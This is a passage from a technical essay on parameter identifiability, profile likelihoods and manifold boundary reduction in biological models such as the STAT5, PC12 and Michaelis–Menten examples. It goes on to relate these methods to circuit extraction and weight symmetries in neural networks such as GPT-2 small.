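which are the phosphorylated STAT5 and the total STAT5 in the cytoplasm. Both come from western blots, which use antibodies to compare amounts of protein but give the results in arbitrary units, so the scale factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ are also unknown. The blots do not directly show how much STAT5 is in the nucleus, how the phosphorylated molecules divide between singles and pairs, or what any of the concentrations are in absolute terms. With the four rates, the two scale factors and the starting concentration $x_1(0)$, there are seven numbers to estimate.

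### Refitting along a grid

For each parameter in turn, the procedure follows the steps that Wieland and colleagues use to find a confidence interval: fix the parameter, refit all the others, and repeat along a grid of values. The lowest costs that the refits reach form a curve called the profile likelihood. For parameter $\theta_i$ it is

$$C_{\mathrm{PL}}(\theta_i) = \min_{\theta_j,\; j \neq i} C(\theta).$$

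A completely flat curve means that the parameter is structurally non-identifiable, because changes in the other parameters can always compensate for a change in it. If the curve has a minimum but levels off below the threshold on one or both sides, the parameter is practically non-identifiable. If the curve crosses the threshold on both sides, the crossing points are the ends of a confidence interval.

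The model $y = ab\,e^{-kt}$ can produce all of these curves. Suppose that the true values of $ab$ and $k$ are both 1, and that the data lie exactly on the curve at all times from zero onwards, with noise of size $\sigma$. If we fix $a$ at any positive value, the refit sets $b$ to $1/a$ and the cost stays at zero, so the profile of $a$ is flat. If we fix $k$ instead, only the product $ab$ can adjust, and the lowest cost is

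$$C_{\mathrm{PL}}(k) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{k-1}{k+1}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, this curve crosses the 95% threshold of 3.84 at 0.57 and 1.77, which gives a finite interval for $k$. With $\sigma = 1$, it never rises above 0.5, so the data cannot exclude any decay rate. The Fisher matrix approximates the curve with a parabola of the same curvature at the minimum. At $\sigma = 1$, the parabola crosses the threshold at about 6.5, which suggests an upper limit on $k$ that does not exist.

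Raue and colleagues found the same discrepancy in the STAT5 data. They used a threshold at which the intervals for all seven parameters should hold together with 68% confidence, and each profile took about a minute to compute. Converted from logarithms, the results for the four rates are:

| Rate | Best fit | Interval from the profile | Interval from the curvature at the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
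| $p_1$, phosphorylation | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.2 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| $p_4$, return from the nucleus | 2.6 | 1.4 to 6.0 | 1.9 to 3.6 |
| $p_3$, entry into the nucleus | 0.32 | 0.07 to infinity | 0.07 to 1.4 |
| $p_2$, pairing | 0.10 | zero to infinity | $10^{-33}$ to $10^{31}$ |

Like $p_2$, the starting concentration and the two scale factors had flat profiles, and all four are flat for the same reason. If every concentration is ten times higher and both scale factors and $p_2$ are ten times lower, the predicted blots stay the same. The lower $p_2$ offsets the square in the pairing term. In the refits, as $x_1(0)$ moved along its grid, $p_2$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ all changed in inverse proportion to it, while the other three parameters stayed the same.

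The data place a lower limit on $p_3$, the rate at which pairs enter the nucleus, but no upper limit. When pairs enter faster, fewer remain in the cytoplasm, and the fit compensates with more unpaired phosphorylated molecules. It can do this because the blot measures only the total of paired and unpaired molecules.

### Choosing the next measurement

Each point on a profile is a complete fitted model. Along the flat or nearly flat stretches, these models fit the data but may predict different hidden concentrations. Raue and colleagues plotted all these predictions and looked for the times at which they differed most. Along the profile of $p_3$, singles and pairs changed in opposite directions, so the group recommended measuring the paired fraction, $x_3/(x_2+x_3)$, between 5 and 30 minutes after stimulation. For the four parameters with flat profiles, the group recommended measuring an absolute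 concentration, because no number of further blots in arbitrary units would help.

They then added two hypothetical measurements to the real data: a starting concentration of 200 ± 20 nanomolar and a paired fraction of 0.90 ± 0.05 at 20 minutes. When they recomputed the profiles, no structural non-identifiability remained, and $p_3$ had a finite interval. Only $p_2$ was still practically non-identifiable. Naming these two measurements is much more specific advice than "collect more data", though the test assumed that the model could fit the values real measurements would have given.

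### Testing the equations without data

Structural identifiability does not depend on the data collected, so modellers can also test it from the equations alone. The example $y = ab\,e^{-kt}$ satisfies $\dot{y} = -ky$ and $y(0) = ab$. Perfect data could establish only these two equations, and $a$ and $b$ appear in them as a product, so measuring $y$ cannot determine $a$ and $b$ separately.

A program called DAISY does the same for larger models. It differentiates and combines the equations to eliminate the hidden concentrations, leaving only the stimulus and the measured quantities, then checks whether the coefficients of the resulting equations determine the parameters uniquely. The exact arithmetic rank method, or EAR, avoids most of this algebra. It picks random whole numbers for the parameters, calculates how the measured quantities and their time derivatives respond to each parameter,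 and finds the rank of the resulting matrix. In the example, the columns for $a$ and $b$ are proportional, so the rank is two although there are three parameters. EAR tests only whether nearby parameter values give different outputs, so unlike DAISY, it would miss the second solution for the mixture of two radioactive substances, whose decay rates can be swapped.

*Comparison of approaches for parameter identifiability analysis of biological systems* (Raue, Karlsson and colleagues, 2014) compares DAISY, EAR and the profile likelihood on another JAK-STAT model, which has 23 parameters and describes how lymphoma cells respond to the signalling protein interleukin-13. All three methods found the same five structurally non-identifiable parameters. EAR took about 30 seconds, the profile likelihood about 30 minutes and DAISY about two hours. The researchers also had to simplify the model by hand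 for DAISY, from 14 equations to ten. Only the profile likelihood used the real data, and it showed that six more parameters were practically non-identifiable, which left 12 of the 23 with finite intervals.

EAR can handle models with around 100 concentrations and 100 parameters, while DAISY may run out of memory on complicated ones. Both need equations in a suitable algebraic form. The profile likelihood works with any equations that a computer can simulate, but every grid point requires a new fit, and a fit that stops at a local minimum distorts the curve. A modeller can shorten the computation by running the profiles in parallel and profiling only the parameters that matter to the question.

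### Sloppy but identifiable, and the reverse

Sloppiness concerns the shape of the ellipsoid of good fits, while the precision of the parameters depends on its size. Chis, Villaverde and colleagues (2016), in *On the relationship between sloppiness and identifiability*, point out that an experiment which halves every axis of the ellipsoid makes every parameter twice as precise without changing the ratio of the eigenvalues. By the criterion of *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, the model is just as sloppy as before. (The 2016 paper prints that criterion with the inequality reversed, but its text makes clear that a ratio below a thousandth counts as sloppy.)

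All four combinations of sloppiness and identifiability occur:

| Model and data | Smallest eigenvalue divided by largest | Precision of the parameters | Sloppy? | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol fermentation, 90 measurements | $10^{-9}$ | Very poor for two of six | Yes | No |
| Chain of 14 reactions, three experiments | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Within 10.5% for all 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Chain of two reactions, one sampling time | About 0.25 | Too poor to be useful | No | No |
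| Straight line through two points | 0.15 | Finite for both | No | Yes |

Chis and colleagues began with 56 simulated measurements of seven of the substances in the chain of 14 reactions. The ratio of the model's smallest eigenvalue to its largest was around $10^{-10}$. They then added two experiments designed to make the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. The model remained sloppy, but the average uncertainty in its parameters fell to 4.7%.

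For the chain of two reactions, "non-identifiable" means that the intervals are too wide to be useful, a looser standard than an infinite interval. Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2018), in *The Geometry of Sloppiness*, constructed an example that meets the stricter standard. Their model has two parameters, $a$ (at least ½) and $b$, and predicts two measurements, $a/r^2$ and $-b/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance of the point $(a, b)$ from the origin. It maps very small circles in parameter space to very small circles of predictions, so the two eigenvalues are equal and the model is not sloppy near any given point. But whenever $a$ or $b$ is very large, both predictions are close to zero, so if the real measurements are within the noise of zero, the confidence region extends to infinity. The straight line in the table is also their example. The review *Observability and Structural Identifiability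 of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) treats the distinction between sloppiness and non-identifiability as settled.

The distinction between sloppiness and identifiability matters when choosing experiments. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* compares plans for studying a simulated six-gene network on a fixed budget. The plan that minimised sloppiness left an average parameter uncertainty of 22.8%. A plan that maximised the smallest eigenvalue reduced this to 16.9%, although its eigenvalue ratio was about 24 times more extreme.

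### Larger models and wrong models

For models with many parameters, Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, propose a substitute for the profile likelihood that requires less computation because it needs no refitting. They take the sensitivities of all the data points to one parameter and subtract the part that a combination of the other parameters' sensitivities can reproduce. If nothing is left, the other parameters can compensate for any small change in this one. Wang and Hao prove that this calculation is a linear approximation to the profile.

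They used it to compare possible measurements for a ten-parameter model of a brain tumour and the immune cells that attack it. In simulations, two parameters were identifiable from counts of tumour cells, five from counts of T cells, and six from both together. They also fitted a neural network with one hidden layer to a sine wave. As they added neurons, a smaller share of the eigenvalues exceeded the cutoff, and the fitted curve became more uncertain between the data points.

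Wang and Hao's method is faster, but it uses a weaker definition of practical identifiability. It requires only that the Fisher matrix at the best fit be invertible, which is a weaker condition than a finite profile interval. The decay rate $k$ in the earlier example passes this test even when the noise is so large that its profile excludes no value. The paper's biological examples have at most ten parameters, so the method's advantage on much larger models is still mostly theoretical.

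None of these methods tests whether the equations are right. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2022) simulated the growth of a tumour spheroid (a small ball of cancer cells) with a four-parameter model in which cells stop dividing where nutrients run short. They then fitted several rival models, with two to eight parameters, to the spheroid's radius. With a measurement error of 20 micrometres, the fitted curves looked the same. When the noise was large but still realistic, a standard score that penalises extra parameters could rule out only the eight-parameter model.

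The simplest of the rivals, the logistic model, has two parameters that such data can determine. It assumes that growth stops at some maximum size and leaves out nutrients. A modeller who insisted on identifiable parameters might therefore choose it over the model that generated the data. Better experiments do not remove the problem, since they can give precise parameters to a model that predicts badly, as White and colleagues found with PC12 cells.

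### A profile for circuits

The profile likelihood suggests a test for circuits in neural networks. An interpretability researcher could forbid one component, search again for the best circuit without it, and see whether faithfulness falls. Let $F(S)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit $S$. For a component $e$ and a maximum circuit size $n$, the equivalent of the profile would be

$$F_{-e}(n) = \max_{S \,\not\ni\, e,\; |S| \leq n} F(S).$$

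If the best score with $e$ forbidden is as high as the best score with $e$ allowed, the faithfulness test cannot establish that $e$ belongs in the explanation. If it is well below that score at every reasonable circuit size, circuits need $e$ to pass the test. Researchers have already carried out the central step of this comparison by searching GPT-2 small for circuits with named edges forbidden. A full profile would repeat the search for every component of a proposed circuit and at several sizes.

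Ablating a component tests only whether a circuit needs it when the rest of the circuit stays fixed. Most rates in the PC12 model seemed indispensable until the other rates were free to compensate. Similarly, a circuit might fail without one of its heads even though a different circuit, using other heads, would succeed.

The choice of search method matters for the same reason. Edge attribution patching scores every edge once, on the intact network, so forbidding one edge leaves the other scores unchanged and adds the next edge on the list without refitting the circuit. ACDC, or a method that learns which edges to drop, could adjust for the missing component but would need a new search each time. Repeated searches might be practical for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, but much less so for its tens of thousands of edges. A failed search would also be weaker evidence than a successful one,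 because the algorithm might have missed a good circuit, just as a fit can stop at a local minimum.

The threshold would also need some thought. For a fitted model, measurement noise determines it, but a faithfulness score has no such noise, and a cutoff like 0.85 is a convention. One could recompute the scores on fresh samples of prompts and count a drop in faithfulness only if it is larger than the variation between samples.

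## Reducing models of enzymes, signalling and the cell cycle

Raue and colleagues responded to undetermined parameters by recommending new measurements. Another option is model reduction, which removes or merges the parameters that the data cannot determine and keeps the combinations that they can. This is easy for $y = AB\,e^{-\theta t}$, where a single parameter can replace the product of $A$ and $B$. In a sloppy model, the loose combinations may each mix dozens of rates, so it is much less obvious what to delete. The manifold boundary approximation method, which Mark Transtrum and Peng Qiu published in 2014, uses the range of predictions that the model can make to choose what to remove.

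### The shape of a model's predictions

A model's predictions for an experiment with $M$ measurements form a point in a space with $M$ axes. As the parameters vary over their allowed values, this point sweeps out a surface, the model manifold, which has one dimension for each structurally identifiable parameter. If the unit on each axis is the measurement error, the distance between two points shows how easily the two parameter settings could be distinguished from the data. The Fisher matrix gives these distances for small parameter changes. Unlike the matrix's eigenvalues, the manifold's shape does not depend on the parameters' units, because changing units relabels the points without moving them.

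According to Transtrum and colleagues, the manifold of a sloppy model has edges, because many parameters can go to zero or infinity without making any prediction infinite. Its widths in different directions also vary greatly, each smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor. They call this shape a hyperribbon because it extends the pattern of an ordinary ribbon, which is long, narrow and very thin, to more dimensions. They attribute the decreasing widths to the smoothness of the predictions. Fixing a few points on a smooth curve largely determines the rest, so each further parameter has less left to change.

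The mixture of two radioactive substances has an edge of this kind. Transtrum (2016) explains in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* that the surface folds along the line where the two decay rates are equal, because swapping them doesn't change the predictions. With unit noise, the model with rates of 1 and 1.2 lies about 0.003 from this edge and 1.35 from the corner where both rates are infinite. Moving to the edge gives $2e^{-\theta t}$, which has one parameter instead of two and makes nearly the same predictions.

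### Following a path to the edge

The method looks for a nearby edge in any model whose predictions a computer can differentiate. The modeller first chooses which outputs to preserve and how accurately, and then repeats five steps:

1. Calculate the Fisher matrix for those outputs and find its sloppiest direction, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Follow a geodesic, the straightest possible path on the manifold, in that direction until the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero.
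3. Read off which parameters are heading for zero or infinity, and whether they are doing so together.
4. Take that limit in the equations, which leaves a model with one parameter fewer.
5. Refit the new model to the predictions of the old one.

The path has to curve in parameter space in order to stay straight on the manifold. If $J$ is the matrix of the predictions' sensitivities to the parameters, and $A$ the second derivative of the predictions in the direction of travel, the path obeys

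$$\frac{d^2\theta}{ds^2} = -F^{-1}J^\top A,$$

where $s$ is the distance covered. At the start, the sloppiest direction is usually a jumble of many parameters. Along the path it rotates, and near the edge only the few parameters involved in the limit are still changing quickly.

An eigenvalue calculated at one point can reveal how far away an edge is. If the predictions depend linearly on a parameter, their sensitivity to its logarithm equals the whole change from setting it to zero. In more complicated cases, the square root of the eigenvalue is still often a good estimate of the distance. For a model of an electrical generator, *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (Evangelou, Stankovic and colleagues, 2024) reports an edge at a distance of $3.8 \times 10^{-5}$, where the eigenvalue had suggested $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$.

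Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, demonstrate the method on the two-step enzyme reaction behind the Michaelis–Menten formula. Enzyme and substrate bind at rate $k_f$ to form a complex $C$, which either falls apart again at rate $k_r$ or releases the product at rate $k_c$. The outputs to preserve are the amounts of product at three times. From their starting point, the path reaches an edge where $k_f$ and $k_r$ become infinite together. To take this limit, divide the equation for the substrate by $k_r$:

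$$\frac{1}{k_r}\frac{d[S]}{dt} = -\frac{k_f}{k_r}[E][S] + [C].$$

The left side vanishes, which leaves $[C] = [E][S]/K_d$ with $K_d = k_r/k_f$. The total amount of enzyme, $E_0 = [E] + [C]$, is constant, so

$$\frac{d[P]}{dt} = k_c[C] = \frac{k_c E_0 [S]}{K_d + [S]}.$$

This is the Michaelis–Menten law, with two parameters instead of three. Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten derived it in 1913 by assuming that binding is fast enough to stay in equilibrium. Following the geodesic gives the same formula without anyone having to think of that assumption first.

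A model can reach this edge even when binding is not fast in the original reaction. At the starting point the three rates are about 2.7, 1.6 and 4.5, so the complex releases product faster than it falls apart, and the 1913 assumption is false. About 85% of the substrate has become product by time 5. With the original ratio $k_r/k_f = 0.61$ as its constant, the reduced law predicts more than 99% conversion by then, but raising the constant to about 2.3 restores the match. Refitting is therefore essential, and the refitted constant no longer has the meaning it had in the derivation.

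A different starting point leads to an edge where $k_r$ goes to zero and binding becomes irreversible. If the starting amounts of enzyme and substrate can vary too, a second round of reduction sends $k_f$ and $k_c$ to infinity and $E_0$ to zero. These limits have to be combined, because the reaction would finish instantly with infinite rates alone and never begin without enzyme. Together they give the Michaelis–Menten law again, now with the constant $k_c/k_f$. Fitting the law to data therefore cannot show which ratio of rates the constant represents.

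### From 48 parameters to two

Transtrum and Qiu also applied the method to the PC12 signalling model. They removed parameters until each remaining one would have a relative standard error of no more than about 37%. How many remained depended on which outputs they chose to preserve:

| Outputs to preserve | Parameters left |
|---|---|
| Every molecule in the model, under the original conditions | 18 |
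| The six proteins with experimental data | 12 |
| Erk activity after EGF or NGF | 6 |
| Erk activity after EGF only | 4 |
| The rough shape of Erk's response to EGF | 2 |

The 12-parameter version has six differential equations, down from nearly thirty in the original. According to Transtrum and colleagues, it fits the same data, makes the same predictions as the original, and is not sloppy.

The surviving parameters are combinations of the old ones. One of the 12 is

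$$\phi = \frac{k_{\text{Rap1→BRaf}}\; K_{\text{BRaf,off}}\; k_{\text{BRaf→Mek}}\; K_{\text{Mek,off}}}{k_{\text{BRaf,off}}\; K_{\text{Rap1→BRaf}}\; k_{\text{Mek,off}}},$$

where arrows mark activation, "off" marks deactivation, and each capital $K$ is a Michaelis constant. It measures the strength of the route from Rap1 through B-Raf to Mek: how fast the proteins switch on, relative to how fast they switch off. The data constrain this strength without constraining any of the seven rates and constants in it. The formula also gives the effect of changing one of them. A mutation that halved the rate at which B-Raf activates Mek would halve $\phi$, and so would one that doubled the rate at which B-Raf switches off.

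The two-parameter version has equations short enough to read directly:

$$\frac{d[\text{Erk}]}{dt} = \theta_1[\text{EGF}] - R\,[\text{Erk}], \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \theta_2[\text{Erk}].$$

EGF activates Erk, active Erk builds up an inhibitor $R$, and $R$ then reduces Erk activity again. $R$ is a rescaled version of the protein P90/Rsk, through which Erk shuts down Sos. The parameter $\theta_1$ combines 16 of the original rates and constants with the amounts of five proteins. Apart from the choice of time unit, the shape of the response depends only on $\theta_1/\sqrt{\theta_2}$, which is about 1.6 for these cells. This version does not reproduce the curve exactly, and Transtrum and Qiu found that using fewer than four parameters caused statistically significant errors.

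Neither $\theta_1$ nor $\theta_2$ contains a rate from the PI3K branch, so in the reduced model a drug that blocks PI3K would leave Erk's response to EGF unchanged. This agrees qualitatively with the experiment that surprised Brown and colleagues. But the reduced model could not predict the drug's effect on Akt, because it no longer includes Akt.

### Two models of the cell cycle

Gelens and colleagues compare a detailed model of the cell cycle in frog embryos with a simpler one. Activity of the protein complex Cyclin B–Cdk1 drives a cell into division and leads to the activation of another complex, APC/C, which destroys Cyclin B and lets the cycle start again. A group of proteins between the two complexes acts as a switch with two stable states, so the cell enters division abruptly.

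The detailed model represents the reactions inside the switch and has five variables and 13 free parameters. The simpler model replaces those reactions with an S-shaped curve, measured in other experiments, that relates Cyclin B–Cdk1 activity to APC/C activity. It has two variables and three free parameters. Both models produce similar oscillations.

Gelens and colleagues then looked for the rates of Cyclin B production and destruction that give a cycle of 40 minutes, to within a minute. In the detailed model, they sampled 5,000 settings of the switch's internal parameters and found a broad region of acceptable rates, because changes inside the switch could compensate for changes in the two rates. The region was much narrower in the simpler model, partly because the measured curve adds new information that fixes the switch's behaviour. The boundary method adds no measurements, so its reduction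 of the PC12 model is not directly comparable with the drop from 13 parameters to three here. Gelens and colleagues note that further measurements could constrain the detailed model too.

They use the comparison to support their wider argument that the sloppiness which helps a model predict also weakens the link between a good fit and the mechanism, so a sloppy model can forecast reliably and still fail as a causal explanation.

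Transtrum and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare estimating every rate in a cell to learning all the properties of water molecules to predict a diffusion constant, which one could simply measure. On this view, the reduced model is the better explanation because it leaves out details that do not affect the behaviour. Gelens and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a minimal model can explain a behaviour by showing that many microscopically different systems share it, and they recommend reducing complex models to find out which details matter. In the cell-cycle example, the simpler model shows more clearly why the cell oscillates, but only the detailed one can explain why the switch has two stable states.

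A harder test for the reduced model comes from two small networks that Transtrum and Qiu also analyzed. Both respond to a signal and then partly return to their earlier level, as Erk does after EGF. In one, the output builds up its own inhibitor. In the other, the input builds up the inhibitor directly. Each network starts with 12 parameters and reduces to four, and the responses of the two are statistically indistinguishable. Leaving aside a cap on the output, the two-parameter versions differ only in how the inhibitor grows:

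$$\frac{dR}{dt} = b \times \text{output} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = b \times \text{input}.$$

The reduction keeps whichever wiring the modeller started with, so it cannot show which wiring a cell uses. An experiment that held the output at a fixed level could distinguish the two, because the output level would affect the inhibitor's growth in the first network but not in the second. A reduced model can be the better explanation of a behaviour if its wiring is right, but the evidence for the wiring has to come from outside the reduction.

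### Choices, failures and cost

The five versions of the PC12 model show that the choice of outputs affects the result most. Transtrum and Qiu argue that small changes, such as measuring at different times, only stretch or compress the manifold and usually preserve its edges. But omitting a molecule from the outputs can flatten whole dimensions.

The modeller also has to decide when to stop removing parameters, because a sloppy model's eigenvalues have no gap to show where the cutoff should be. Evangelou and colleagues chose a cutoff for their generator model that left six of its 11 parameters. Most of the reduced model's errors were below a few percent, though two quantities were off by up to 10%. They checked the choice by separately estimating the number of dimensions from 10,000 simulations, without using the equations. This also gave six dimensions and the same six parameters.

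One model can have several reductions, and they may disagree about the mechanism. Transtrum gives an example in which $A$ activates its own inhibitor $B$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (1-A) - k_2AB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = k_1A(1-B).$$

At one edge, $k_1$ goes to zero and $k_2$ to infinity while their product stays fixed. The inhibitor is scarce but powerful, and the feedback remains. At the opposite edge, $k_1$ goes to infinity, $B$ stays at 1, and the inhibition is constant, so there is no feedback. Transtrum reports from experience that in larger models the order of the reduction steps varies but the final model is largely the same, though no theorem guarantees this.

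Some models have no suitable edges, such as a linear model fitted by least squares, whose manifold is a flat plane that extends forever. Others have edges, but a geodesic can miss them if the surface curves sharply, as happened twice during the PC12 reduction. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (Freeborn, 2024) states the underlying assumption that this kind of reduction works only if the system has regularities that allow a shorter description.

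The method also takes considerable work, because a computer must recalculate the Fisher matrix all along each path and a person must recognise each limit and work it out in the equations. Transtrum and Qiu estimated that it could handle several hundred parameters. *A CRISP approach to QSP* (2025) applies the method to drug modelling, where the same few limits tend to recur, such as very fast reactions that stay in equilibrium and very slow ones that effectively switch off. Software might eventually recognise these limits automatically.

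### Circuit extraction as a kind of reduction

Extracting a circuit from a neural network resembles this procedure, though this comparison is an inference from how the two methods work, not an established result. In both, researchers start with a large model, choose a behaviour, and remove parts as long as the behaviour stays the same within some tolerance. In ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, a threshold serves as this tolerance. *MechRL* (2026) also treats the search as a sequence of decisions about which edge to remove, and trains an agent to make them.

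A circuit for subject–verb agreement also depends on the chosen outputs. It is a reduction for the prompts and measure used to find it, just as the four-parameter PC12 model is a reduction for Erk's response to EGF. Gelens and colleagues' caution about reduced models applies here too. If the behaviour persists without a component, the reduced description does not need that component, but the component may still contribute in the full system.

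The main difference is that circuit algorithms only delete edges, whereas boundary reduction can also merge parts by changing several parameters together. In Transtrum's example, material flows from $A$ to $B$ and then to $C$. If the second step is very fast, boundary reduction sends that step's rate to infinity and replaces the chain with a direct flow from $A$ to $C$. Deleting either link would stop the flow from $A$ to $C$.

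Coordinated changes also matter for networks. Suppose one edge adds 5 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 5. Removing either changes the score by 5, so an algorithm that tests them one at a time keeps both, although removing them together would leave the score unchanged. The resulting circuit is faithful but larger than necessary, and its diagram doesn't show that the two edges cancel.

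Boundary reduction has at least one direct application to artificial neurons. Transtrum takes a neuron with two inputs,

$$y = \tanh(\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2 + \theta_3),$$

and finds edges where all three parameters become infinite while their ratios stay fixed. The output is then always 1 or −1, and the neuron has become a perceptron, an older kind of unit that divides its inputs with a straight line. The two remaining parameters give the position of the line. When the weights are already large, doubling all of them barely affects the output, so their overall size is a sloppy direction. Setting one of them to zero would move the line and could change many answers. Transtrum argues that repeated reductions would turn a network of such neurons into a composition of perceptrons, but the example does not involve a trained network.

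Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, which simplifies formulas that a computer has evolved to fit data. They separate how sensitive the predictions are to a parameter from how close the fitted model is to a simpler one. To test whether a parameter $\theta_k$ could be zero, they calculate

$$d^2 = \frac{\theta_k^2}{(F^{-1})_{kk}},$$

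the square of its fitted value divided by its uncertainty when all the others are free to vary. A sensitive parameter can be removable if its fitted value is near zero, and an insensitive one may still make a small contribution that nothing else can replace. They also test whether a parameter could be infinite or equal to another one, then refit each simplified formula and check its predictions on held-out data. An existing method for pruning neural networks uses a similar distance, but, as Guidetti and colleagues point out, it considers only setting weights to zero.

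Another difference is that boundary reduction refits the model after every step, while circuit extraction normally leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Refitting might allow smaller circuits, because the remaining parts could make up for the missing ones. But they might do so by learning computations that the removed parts performed, and the result would then no longer describe how the original network produced the behaviour. A boundary reduction of a language model would also have to start from a much coarser description of the model, because even GPT-2 small has more than 100 million weights, far beyond the several hundred parameters that Transtrum and Qiu thought practical.

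## The weights of deep networks

Boundary reduction searches for directions in which a model's parameters can move with almost no change in its predictions. Deep networks have many such directions. Along some of them, the predictions do not change at all because of the architecture, and the weights are structurally non-identifiable. Along others, the predictions change very slightly, apparently mostly because of the data, and strictly speaking only these directions are sloppy.

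### Changes that leave the function alone

A ReLU unit, a common type of hidden unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one such unit, an inner weight $w$ and an outer weight $v$:

$$f(x) = v\,\mathrm{relu}(wx).$$

With $w = 2$ and $v = 3$, the output is $6x$ for positive $x$. Doubling the inner weight and halving the outer one gives the same function, since $3\,\mathrm{relu}(2x) = 1.5\,\mathrm{relu}(4x)$. Any other pair of positive weights whose product is 6 also gives this function.

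The Fisher matrix picks this up. For positive $x$, the output's sensitivity to $w$ is $vx = 3x$ and its sensitivity to $v$ is $wx = 2x$, so a single measurement with unit noise gives

$$F = x^2\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Leaving aside the factor $x^2$, the eigenvalues are 13 and 0. The eigenvector for zero is $(2, -3)$, the direction of the rescaling, which raises the inner weight and lowers the outer one by the same percentage. However, a straight step in that direction soon leaves the curve $wv = 6$. A 10% step gives weights of 2.2 and 2.7, whose product is 5.94. The curve becomes a straight line in the logarithms of the weights, so a straight step of any length along it keeps the product at 6.

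A unit with many connections has the same freedom, because one can multiply all its incoming weights and its bias by a positive number and divide all its outgoing weights by the same number. Attention heads have more freedom. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that two of a head's weight matrices affect the output only through their product. In GPT-2 small, one can therefore insert any invertible 64-by-64 matrix between them, followed by its inverse, without changing the output. This gives 4,096 free directions per head and about 590,000 in the whole model, equal to roughly half a percent of its number of weights.

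Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, also preserves the function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. These orderings are separate points in parameter space, and no path of equivalent settings connects them, so they add no zero eigenvalues. The two radioactive substances with interchangeable decay rates were a smaller example of this symmetry.

*Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) cites a proof that, for some ReLU architectures, reordering neurons and rescaling weights are the only changes that preserve the network's function. Someone who knew such a network's output for every possible input could therefore determine its weights up to these changes. Knowing the outputs only approximately is less useful, because two networks can compute nearly the same function even though no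 reordering and rescaling of the two brings their weights close together, as another proof cited in the paper shows.

Chatterjee and Sudijono's own result is that non-identifiability gives networks an advantage. They compare logistic regression, $\sigma(\alpha + \beta x)$, with the small network

$$\gamma + \delta\,\sigma(\alpha + \beta x),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that the probability of some outcome is slightly above one half when $x$ is far from zero in either direction, and slightly below one half when $x$ is near zero. The best logistic fit is then a flat line at one half. A gentle slope doesn't help because the pattern is symmetrical, and a steep curve makes predictions near 0 and 1, which are far too extreme. The network can shrink a steep step with $\delta$ and raise it with $\gamma$. It can therefore predict a slightly higher probability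 beyond some point on the right, which beats the flat line.

Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that the best-fitting network does better than a constant whenever the inputs carry any information about the average outcome. They also prove that, for any smooth model that meets two identifiability conditions, the best fit to some learnable relationship is a constant. The Fisher matrix must be invertible at the constant prediction, and parameter settings with nearly the same output must themselves be nearly the same. The small network meets neither condition. Its parameter $\delta$ lets it make small steps, but when $\delta$ is zero, the output is $\gamma$ whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The theorem concerns weights at which a network outputs a constant, so it does not show how loosely a task determines the weights of a network that has learned something.

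### Eigenvalues near zero

For trained networks, researchers usually study the Fisher matrix or the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues show that if the loss is the squared difference between a network's outputs and its original outputs, the Hessian is built from products of sensitivities, like the Fisher matrix.

Each number a network predicts can contribute at most one non-zero eigenvalue to its Fisher matrix. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. For each picture, a network predicts ten probabilities that add up to 1, so only nine are free, which makes 450,000 free numbers in total. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on these pictures, including one with 43.9 million weights. At least 98.9% of the eigenvalues of that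 network's Fisher matrix on the training pictures must therefore be exactly zero. Symmetries account for only some of these zeros, and more pictures would make many of the others positive.

Measurements of real networks consistently show most eigenvalues near zero and a few very large ones, according to Chatterjee and Sudijono's summary of this work. That pattern alone does not establish sloppiness. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, a plot with a linear axis shows one or two large values and a crowd at zero. A spectrum with a clean gap looks the same on such a plot, so a logarithmic axis is needed to tell them apart.

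In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) plotted the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix between features of photographs, text and birdsong. In all three cases, the eigenvalues were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. Two of these researchers and another colleague had earlier found that the spectra of a network's Hessian and Fisher matrix are closely related to the spectrum of its inputs. Networks trained on such data are therefore probably sloppy in the strict sense, in addition to having exact freedoms. This need not hold for every network. Chatterjee and Sudijono mention an analysis of networks with one hidden layer, random weights and Gaussian inputs, in which the spectrum stayed well away from zero.

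### Many networks on one path

The 2023 study by Mao and colleagues looked at predictions during training and ignored the weights. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, training algorithm, regularisation, treatment of the images and starting weights. Saving each network about 70 times during training gave them 151,407 models. They represented each model by the probabilities it assigned to all ten categories for every training picture, and measured the distance between two models $P$ and $Q$ by

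$$d(P, Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)},$$

where $p_n(c)$ and $q_n(c)$ are the probabilities that they give to category $c$ for picture $n$. The distance is zero if the models agree on every picture.

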